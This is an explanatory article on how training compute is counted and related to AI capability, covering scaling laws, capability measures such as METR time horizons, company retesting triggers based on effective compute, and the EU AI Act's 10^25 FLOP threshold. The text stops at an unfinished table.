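# Training compute as a measure of AI capability steps, and where it breaks down

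## What training compute measures and how it relates to capability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, but training compute is a total, not a rate. The totals for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have more than twenty digits.

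Since 2023, lawmakers and AI companies have adopted rules, called compute triggers, that impose duties when a model's training compute passes a fixed amount or grows by a fixed factor. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and California set one at 10^26, while some developers have promised to repeat their safety tests whenever compute has grown by a set multiple. These rules all rest on the well-supported finding that models trained with more compute have tended to be better at most things. But a trigger works as intended only if a given increase in compute corresponds to a comparable increase in capability, and that depends on several links between the two, each of which can hold or fail separately.

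### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts little by little. Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter on every token, a short formula gives the count:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. Training then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 more. Chinchilla, a model DeepMind described in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4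 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, compares the formula with a layer-by-layer count for six smaller models. The full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the formula's result. Estimates for real training runs can differ more. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, while its developers published 5.76 × 10^23 and Hoffmann and colleagues calculated 6.3 × 10^23. A difference of a quarter hardly matters when legal thresholds are powers of ten, unless a model is very close to one. Many recent models are also "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models,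 N has to be the number of parameters used for each token, not the total.

Someone who doesn't know N or D can estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a detailed defence of compute triggers as a regulatory tool, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of Chinchilla's size would take about 3,100 chips a week, and in practice more, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Regulators like the measure for much the same reason, since a developer can estimate the total before training begins and a cloud provider can check it afterwards without seeing the model.

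### What goes into the total

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and the formula above counts the compute used in this stage. All later training is post-training. Much of it teaches the model to follow instructions or to refuse dangerous requests. One part, reasoning training, uses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and rewards long chains of steps that end in a right answer. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time someone runs it, including the compute for all the tokens it generates on the way to an answer. Training compute excludes it, however much it improves the result.

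According to an essay by the research group Epoch AI, written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so there was little reason to argue about the rest. In 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models came out, Heim and Koessler recommended leaving post-training out of the count. It usually added around 1% to the pretraining total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of (excluding one small robotics model), and the research linking compute to performance covered only pretraining. They also doubted that post-training would let a model "leapfrog" several generations of compute scaling. Epoch AI has since argued that a FLOP of reasoning training adds far more capability than a further FLOP of pretraining. If so, a simple total gives equal weight to FLOPs that have very different effects on capability.

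### From compute to loss

The best-established link in the chain runs from compute to loss. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and take the negative logarithm; the loss is the average over many tokens. Lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

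L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because human text is not fully predictable. The middle term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the last term is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text.

Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D), so a developer with ten times Chinchilla's compute can multiply each by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The table shows two such tenfold increases in compute, calculated with the 2022 constants and with a corrected set from 2024.

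| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss, 2022 constants | Predicted loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

With the 2022 constants, ten times the compute lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.86, which raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token from 14.4% to 15.5%. The next tenfold increase lowers the loss by less, 0.05 compared with 0.07. But each tenfold increase removes the same share, about 29%, of the avoidable loss, meaning the loss above the floor of 1.69. This regularity makes a compute trigger look reasonable, because equal factors of compute give equal steps as long as progress is measured as the proportion of avoidable loss removed.

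Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the published chart by reading each dot's position and colour from the graphics file. They refitted the formula and found that the original constants did not match the data. One cause was that the original paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the original fitting program stopped too early, which the DeepMind team confirmed. The refit raises the floor to 1.82 and reduces the value of the tenfold step from 0.07 to 0.05.

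Hoffmann and colleagues' practical advice held up better than their fitted constants. They had told developers to grow parameters and data at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size. Their faulty constants implied 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the algebra behind this. The optimal number of parameters grows as training compute raised to the power β / (α + β), where α and β are the exponents for parameters and data. When the exponents are nearly equal, that power is close to one half, and the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with scale.

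Two limits on the law matter for triggers. First, Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their curve bent slightly towards the top of its range but left this for later work, so the formula may not hold for today's much larger models. Second, the law describes developers who want the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey which otherwise finds that loss falls smoothly and predictably with compute, stresses that the ratio of 20 is optimal only for that purpose. A company that expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because it costs less to run. Such a model will have used more training compute than its loss would suggest.

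Chinchilla and Gopher used the same amount of training compute, so no compute trigger could have distinguished them, but Chinchilla was more capable. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

### From loss to capability

Regulators care about whether a model can write working malware or guide someone through a laboratory protocol, rather than about its loss as such. The relationship between loss and performance on tasks like these is much less regular than the relationship between compute and loss.

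Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla and Gopher on 19 collections of text, including patents, court opinions, subtitles and computer code, and Chinchilla predicted all of them better. Its advantage on the exam was less consistent. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four. Scores rose from 49% with Gopher to 67% with Chinchilla in conceptual physics, but fell from 37% to 32% in college mathematics. Some subjects have only about a hundred questions, so a few of these differences are surely noise, but the contrast between an 18-point gain in conceptual physics and no gain in machine learning is hard to attribute to chance.

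Part of the unevenness arises because many useful tasks require every step in a series to go right. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.90, it completes the task 0.90^10 of the time, or 35%. Success rises to 60% if the reliability of each step is 0.95, and to 90% if it is 0.99. At lower reliability, an improvement from 0.50 to 0.55 per step raises success on the whole task only from 0.1% to 0.25%, a change too small for an ordinary test to detect. The length of task that a model completes half the time also rises steeply, from about 7 steps at a reliability of 0.90 to 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. These calculations assume that errors are independent and that any error fails the task, although a real agent can sometimes notice a mistake and repair it. Still, they show how a steady decline in errors can have little visible effect on task success for a long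 time and then produce a sharp rise.

Researchers disagree about whether such leaps are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. On tasks such as three-digit addition, scores stayed near chance as training compute grew by several powers of ten, then rose steeply. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the scoring produced the effect. Most of the claimed cases used all-or-nothing scores, such as an exact match with the right answer. When they rescored arithmetic by how many characters a model got wrong, scores improved gradually instead of jumping. They also created apparent emergence in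 image models by choosing a harsh enough score.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. It found that on some benchmarks models stayed at chance until loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous scoring. So emergence does not seem to be entirely a result of how benchmarks are scored.

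The dispute over apparent jumps in capability matters less for compute triggers than its intensity suggests. Heim and Koessler note that these jumps arise because people often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as an exactly right answer or a car that does not crash. An attack on a computer network also either works or fails, so a model that gets 80% of the way in has not done 80% of the damage. A smoother score could in principle give advance warning, but someone would have to choose the right one beforehand, which Heim and Koessler call a complex problem. They also note that larger models did worse than smaller ones on a few tasks, and that performance on some of those tasks recovered in even larger models.

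### Measuring capability without compute

Testing whether compute tracks capability requires a measure of capability that is not itself calculated from compute. The basic measure is the benchmark, a fixed set of problems with an agreed scoring method. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and compare, but their percentage scores cannot exceed 100. Once the best models score in the nineties, researchers can no longer use the test to tell them apart. A gain from 50 to 60 percent also does not necessarily reflect the same improvement in capability as a gain from 85 to 95.

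Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling one model a big leap and another a small one requires an interval scale, on which each unit means the same amount of "better", as each degree Celsius means the same amount of "hotter". AI has no such scale. Every available measure tracks something related to capability, but equal steps on the measure may correspond to very unequal steps in capability. If he is right, the claim that each fourfold increase in compute brings "the same" gain has no defined meaning. The objection is fair, and it applies to every figure in the next few paragraphs. But safety testing doesn't need an interval scale. It needs to determine whether a model has passed the level at which a particular danger begins, and a scale that ranks capability in order is enough for that.

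Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is the most widely used attempt to measure AI capability on a single scale. It combines many benchmarks using a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability, so AI models can be ranked together even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, 5 points above the previous record, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it.

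A single capability index averages over subjects in which models can rank differently. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the index by subject for an earlier pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) and in mathematics, where it scored 170, but trailed in software engineering (164 to 167). Which model had taken the larger step therefore depends on which abilities one is worried about. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own daily work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The choice of what to test also introduces bias. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer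 and reinforcement learning therefore works best. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without checkable answers.

The other common measure uses a more natural unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the model can work, and models usually finish far faster than people do. It also averages over uneven performance. On tasks of roughly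 two hours, a model with a horizon of about that length always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026 and found a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period but about 131 days from 2023 onwards. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by a little over 3 in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 10.

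The growth rate of METR's time horizons has held up well, but the horizons themselves are less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The uncertainty is greater for long tasks, which are scarce and expensive to time. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert labour. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR later marked anything above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable. The new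 tasks in November were a response to this.

Doublings of time horizon are not equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are factors of ten. This complicates any attempt to match factors of compute to factors of time horizon.

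METR's test tasks also differ from ordinary work because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which most jobs lack. For its November update, METR tried some tasks that call for judgement, including designing new evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of the models' evaluations useful, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with what OpenAI and Google had disclosed about AI on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. These ratios are rough because the two sides of the comparison cover different tasks, but rounding does not explain a gap that large. Time horizons are good evidence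 of how fast models are improving at checkable software work, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

### Effective compute

One response to the weakness of raw compute is to correct it. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations, through better model designs, training methods and data. Effective compute puts this gain into the total:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

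In the loss table above, which uses the 2022 constants, reaching a loss of 1.86 takes 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If a developer with improved methods reaches the same loss with 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the efficiency gain is tenfold and the model's effective compute is 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Published estimates of how fast this gain grows differ a good deal. A related figure, the compute-equivalent gain, measures a single improvement as the factor by which pretraining compute would have to increase to give the same benefit. Heim and Koessler cite estimates of 5 to 20 times for the methods developers apply after pretraining.

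Effective compute depends on how "the same performance" is measured. A method may cut the compute needed by a factor of ten when measured by loss, by a factor of fifty on mathematics problems, and not at all on translation, so the same model has a different effective compute on each measure. The figure also depends on when in development the model is tested and whether it may reason at length before answering. Heim and Koessler thought the idea promising enough that it could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but they advised regulators against using it for now and considered it best suited to companies' internal use. Effective compute also lacks much of what made training compute attractive, because nobody can know it before training the model and outsiders cannot check it from electricity bills and chip counts. Working it out requires tests that already measure part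 of the capability it was supposed to stand in for.

### Selecting models and measuring steps

Rules use compute for two different jobs, and the evidence supports them very unequally.

Regulators can use training compute to pick out the few released models that might be dangerous and need closer examination. Heim and Koessler defend compute for this purpose and hardly any other. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but because each correlation is imperfect, they call the whole chain a "very crude proxy". They want compute to be an "initial filter", with tests of the model itself used to determine what safeguards it needs. Epoch AI reaches a similar view but warns that even the filter gets worse as the compute count leaves out more of what makes models capable. A rough ordering is enough for this purpose, as long as the most capable models mostly fall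 above the compute threshold. If a harmless model is also above it, the later tests will show that the model is harmless.

Training compute is also used to measure how far models have advanced since the last test. A developer that has tested one model, found it safe enough, and then built a better one needs to know whether the old results still apply. One possible rule is to require new tests after, say, a fourfold increase in compute. This takes much stronger assumptions than using compute to rank models. The rule assumes that a fourfold increase brings a similar gain in capability this year as it did last year, and that little of importance changes while compute stays the same.

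Training compute can work for selecting models to test but fail for deciding when to retest them. Suppose a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and reasoning training for the next version added 5% to the total. Both versions are above the European threshold, so a selection rule covers both. But compute has grown by a factor of only 1.05, so the fourfold rule doesn't require a retest, whether the new version is slightly better at mathematics or has gone from failing most problems to solving them. This kind of error tends to stay hidden because no one runs the test that would have exposed it, whereas later tests correct a selection rule that includes too many models.

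## Company policies that call for new tests when compute grows by a set factor

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each said they would repeat their tests for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor, which was four at Anthropic, two at OpenAI and six at Google DeepMind. Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as more operations, so these rules were more careful than a plain count of FLOP, but they still treated a factor of compute as a unit of progress. All three have since dropped the factor.

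### The original triggers

Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a policy, in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. It committed to testing its models "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training", and also every three months (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic explained that thorough tests are slow and models come in discrete sizes, so a model could pass a danger level between two tests. Testing at regular intervals of compute would limit how far the model could go past that level. Anthropic added that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of compute.

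OpenAI chose a doubling from the start. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to testing as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". OpenAI's own summary, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was narrower: "every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". The framework did not define effective compute. If the term counts every improvement in method, it already includes breakthroughs, so mentioning them either repeats the compute trigger or covers gains that OpenAI's measure would miss. The framework set no time interval for the tests, although it required OpenAI's safety team to report to the company's leadership every month.

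Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had the widest spacing between tests. The company said it was aiming, rather than committing, to run tests for every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress.

If effective compute grows a hundredfold, a policy that calls for new tests at every twofold increase requires six rounds of tests. A fourfold threshold requires three rounds, and a sixfold threshold requires two.

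### Turning a new model into a multiple of compute

Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly what it would have taken to train the model without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. It proposed to work this out by tracking how capabilities scale, and gave loss on a test set as an example. Anthropic did not publish a full procedure, but the definition implies one:

1. Choose a baseline recipe, meaning the model design, data and training method of a given date, and train models of several sizes with it.
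2. Measure the loss of each model on the same test text and fit a curve of loss against training compute.
3. Measure the new model's loss on that text.
4. Find the point on the old curve with the same loss, read off the compute, and divide it by the effective compute of the last model tested.

Suppose the last model a company tested was Chinchilla, and that the 2022 constants describe the company's recipe. Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and its predicted loss is 1.937. The company then trains a new model with better methods and twice the compute, 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and measures a loss of 1.890. On the old curve, reaching 1.890 takes about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times Chinchilla's total, so effective compute has grown fourfold. Extra operations and better methods each contributed a factor of two. A rule that calls for new tests when effective compute grows fourfold now applies, even though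 raw compute has only doubled.

The result is fragile because a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in compute. If the new model's loss were 1.900 instead of 1.890, the factor would be 2.9 and no test would be due. At 1.880, it would be 5.6. The result also depends on the curve, since a fall in loss that counts as fourfold growth with the 2022 constants counts as about sevenfold growth with the corrected 2024 ones. The choice of test text is a bigger problem than random error, because effective compute differs from one measure to another, while a company can reduce random error by averaging the loss over many millions of tokens.

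A company can also build the curve from benchmark scores, which are closer to what safety testers care about but much noisier. Suppose scores on a test rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A fourfold increase then adds about 6 points, and a twofold increase only about 3. A model that gets 60% of 200 questions right has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, which is larger than the gain from doubling compute.

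In October 2024, Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy, which defined effective compute more fully. An increase of K in effective compute now meant an improvement on relevant tasks equal to that from scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted combination of datasets relevant to the dangers it tracked, such as coding and science. Combining datasets reduces noise, but the result depends on the weights. Suppose a model gains the equivalent of sixteen times the compute in coding and nothing in science. If the weights apply to the logarithms of the factors, equal weights give a combined factor of four, which is enough to require new tests. Giving science three times the weight of coding reduces the factor to two, which isn't enough. Anthropic called the method "an open research question" and said it might replace effective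 compute with another measure.

### Models that share no loss

Two models' losses are comparable only if both models predict the same text in the same way. Developers split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token, but dividing the total loss by the number of characters mostly solves this problem.

No similar fix exists for a difference in training objective. A model can improve greatly at mathematics during reasoning training while its loss on ordinary text stays the same or gets worse. Its effective compute, as measured on the old curve, would hardly have changed.

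The company could switch to a mathematics benchmark and estimate how much pretraining the old recipe would have needed to reach the new score. But if the new model scores higher than any model trained with the old recipe, the company would have to extrapolate, perhaps over several powers of ten, and the old recipe might never have reached that score at any scale. On a test where long reasoning doesn't help, the same model would get a factor close to one. The factor then depends mostly on the choice of test, so a fourfold threshold is no longer meaningful.

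Anthropic's 2023 definition counted improvements in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In 2024 the company described the improvement as one "from a pretrained model" and planned to track it during pretraining, while a separate trigger based on elapsed time covered fine-tuning and similar gains. The planned measure would therefore have missed reasoning training, which OpenAI had introduced to the public with its o1 model a month earlier.

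Anthropic also tried to express danger in units of compute, which proved difficult. Under version 1.0 of its policy, tests were supposed to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Designing such a test requires knowing how performance on, say, a biological weapons task will change as compute grows. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that, a year later, it found that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the factor of six. It could not predict the distance confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

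The 2023 policy also used compute to limit how much extra training its tests had to allow for. A model counted as dangerous if it already had a listed capability or could gain one through post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. Version 2.0 replaced both the 1% figure and the factor of six with general requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which includes a log of past changes, explains the change on the grounds that specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

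### The calendar as a fallback

Developers can improve a finished model without another large training run, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind also used triggers based on time. In 2023, Anthropic set a three-month interval to catch improvements in fine-tuning and in the tools around a model. In 2024, it changed this to "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods". Elicitation means getting the best performance out of an existing model through better prompts or software. Anthropic said it counted these months by the calendar because it had no metric that could estimate the effect of such improvements more precisely.

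Anthropic lengthened the interval because testing every three months had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. It also said that its most recent round had finished three days late and that it wanted to avoid rushed work. Both reasons concern the time testing takes, not how fast models were improving. Under the new wording, Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed or effective compute had quadrupled. The LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* argued that a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months would be better.

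At a steady rate of progress, a timer would usually have set off new tests before a compute trigger did. Anthropic's 2026 policy gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, effective compute takes about 3.8 months to double, 7.6 months to quadruple and 9.8 months to grow sixfold. A three-month timer would run out before any of these increases, and a six-month timer would run out before the fourfold one. Effective compute would have to grow more than 16-fold a year to reach a fourfold increase before a six-month timer ran out, or more than 256-fold a year to reach it before a three-month timer did. A compute trigger therefore matters mainly when progress is uneven, as when a company starts training a much larger model soon after its last round of tests.

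Elapsed time is also an imperfect unit, because progress can speed up. Six months multiplies the time horizon by about 1.8 at METR's original growth rate and by about 3.2 at its November 2026 rate. But a calendar trigger has a great advantage over a compute trigger, because it goes off even if a company's measurements miss the improvement entirely.

### What replaced the compute factors

| Policy | Compute trigger | Time trigger |
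|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute | Every 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None for tests |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every 6x in effective compute (an aim) | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress (an aim) |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x or more in effective compute | 6 months of fine-tuning and elicitation gains |
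| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | None | Periodic tests, no fixed interval |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | None for tests |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 4x or more in effective compute | 6 months of fine-tuning and elicitation gains |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | A risk report every 3 to 6 months |

Anthropic kept its factor the longest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) has the same fourfold and six-month triggers and the same definition of effective compute as the version before it. Anthropic removed the factor in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer has the capability assessment section that contained the factor.

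Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months covering all its public models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, but the policy sets no numerical threshold for this. The policy also doesn't include a reason for dropping the factor of four. Its change log describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate announcement for the reasoning. The introduction explains why Anthropic stopped promising certain safeguards regardless of what its competitors do. It cites a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that pauses alone may leave less careful ones to set the pace, but this has no direct bearing on when to test.

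OpenAI dropped its twofold compute trigger in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. The examples include every frontier model meant for outside use, and "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The change log lists twelve changes but omits the removal of the twofold trigger. OpenAI also observes that advances in reasoning can "unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". It offers this as a reason for faster, automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, though it would also be a good reason to stop relying on compute.

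OpenAI's later decisions also rest on capability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, explains that the company's Preparedness Framework, unlike this legal document, does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework again after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold.

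Anthropic's policy still uses compute factors to describe the speed of progress. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research enough to double the pace of progress. As an illustration, Anthropic takes the year of ninefold growth in effective compute and calculates that a year at double speed would bring about 81-fold growth (9 × 9), as much as two ordinary years. OpenAI again moved further from compute. In 2023, its example of fully autonomous AI research was finding and validating a twofold improvement in compute efficiency. In 2025, it defined the highest level of self-improvement partly by how quickly AI could produce a new generation of models, and gave the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 as an example.

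### Multiples compared with fixed totals

A factor has advantages over a fixed amount of compute as a trigger for retesting. Once every leading model is above 10^25 FLOP, that threshold no longer helps developers decide which models to retest. A factor is measured from the last model tested, so it works at any scale and nobody has to keep raising it. It also fits the scaling law better, because the law relates progress to multiples of compute. Adding 10^25 FLOP doubles a training run of 10^25 but increases a run of 10^26 by only a tenth. If the factor is measured in effective compute, a company also can't avoid a test just by finding a way to train an equally strong model with less compute.

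Outsiders can estimate raw training compute, but they can't check a company's figure for effective compute. To check a claim that effective compute has grown by a factor of 3.5, they would need the company's old training recipe, the results of the smaller runs behind the curve, the test data and how it was weighted, and access to the new model. Companies guard most of this as trade secrets. They also choose the baseline and the datasets, and in the Chinchilla example an error of 0.01 in the loss was enough to decide whether a test was due. Even in good faith, a team under pressure to release a model could choose a reasonable method that gave 3.5 when another reasonable method gave 5.

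Anthropic's rule became harder to check when the company replaced the number with a judgement. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures. A reviewer with access to the training records could have recalculated a reported factor of 3.5 and disputed it. A decision that a new model is not "significantly more capable" is harder to dispute, because Anthropic has not said how large a difference would count.

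## The European Union's 10^25 line

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to classify models before anyone tests them. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It is then classified as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. The Act mainly uses compute to pick out models, which is a less demanding use than in the companies' old policies, where compute determined when to test again.

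The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever a better model appears, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. Most disputes about the threshold come from this mismatch.

### What happens above the line

The duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the model and offers it in the EU under its own name. *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the line, or after the provider learns that it will. The provider can learn this before training starts, because companies reserve their chips in advance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect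 the model and its hardware against theft. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork only if they are below the line.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, although models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year after the duties began. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

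A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, for example with benchmark results showing that its model is well behind the best. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require the provider to supply evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, and keep the provider's duties in force while the Commission decides. The Commission also considers how far above the line the model is. It doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control.

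The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in *Annex XIII* include the model's parameters, training data and compute, and *Recital 111* adds its number of users, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months or more after designation if it has new reasons. The Act's systemic-risk duties apply to a highly capable model that used little compute only if the Commission designates it.

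The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the whole law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, based on an internal Commission note. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

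The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, as described in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. It did not change the compute threshold, which is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

### What counts towards the total

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their broad principle is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including post-training, which Heim and Koessler had wanted to leave out. The main rules are as follows.

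| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25? |
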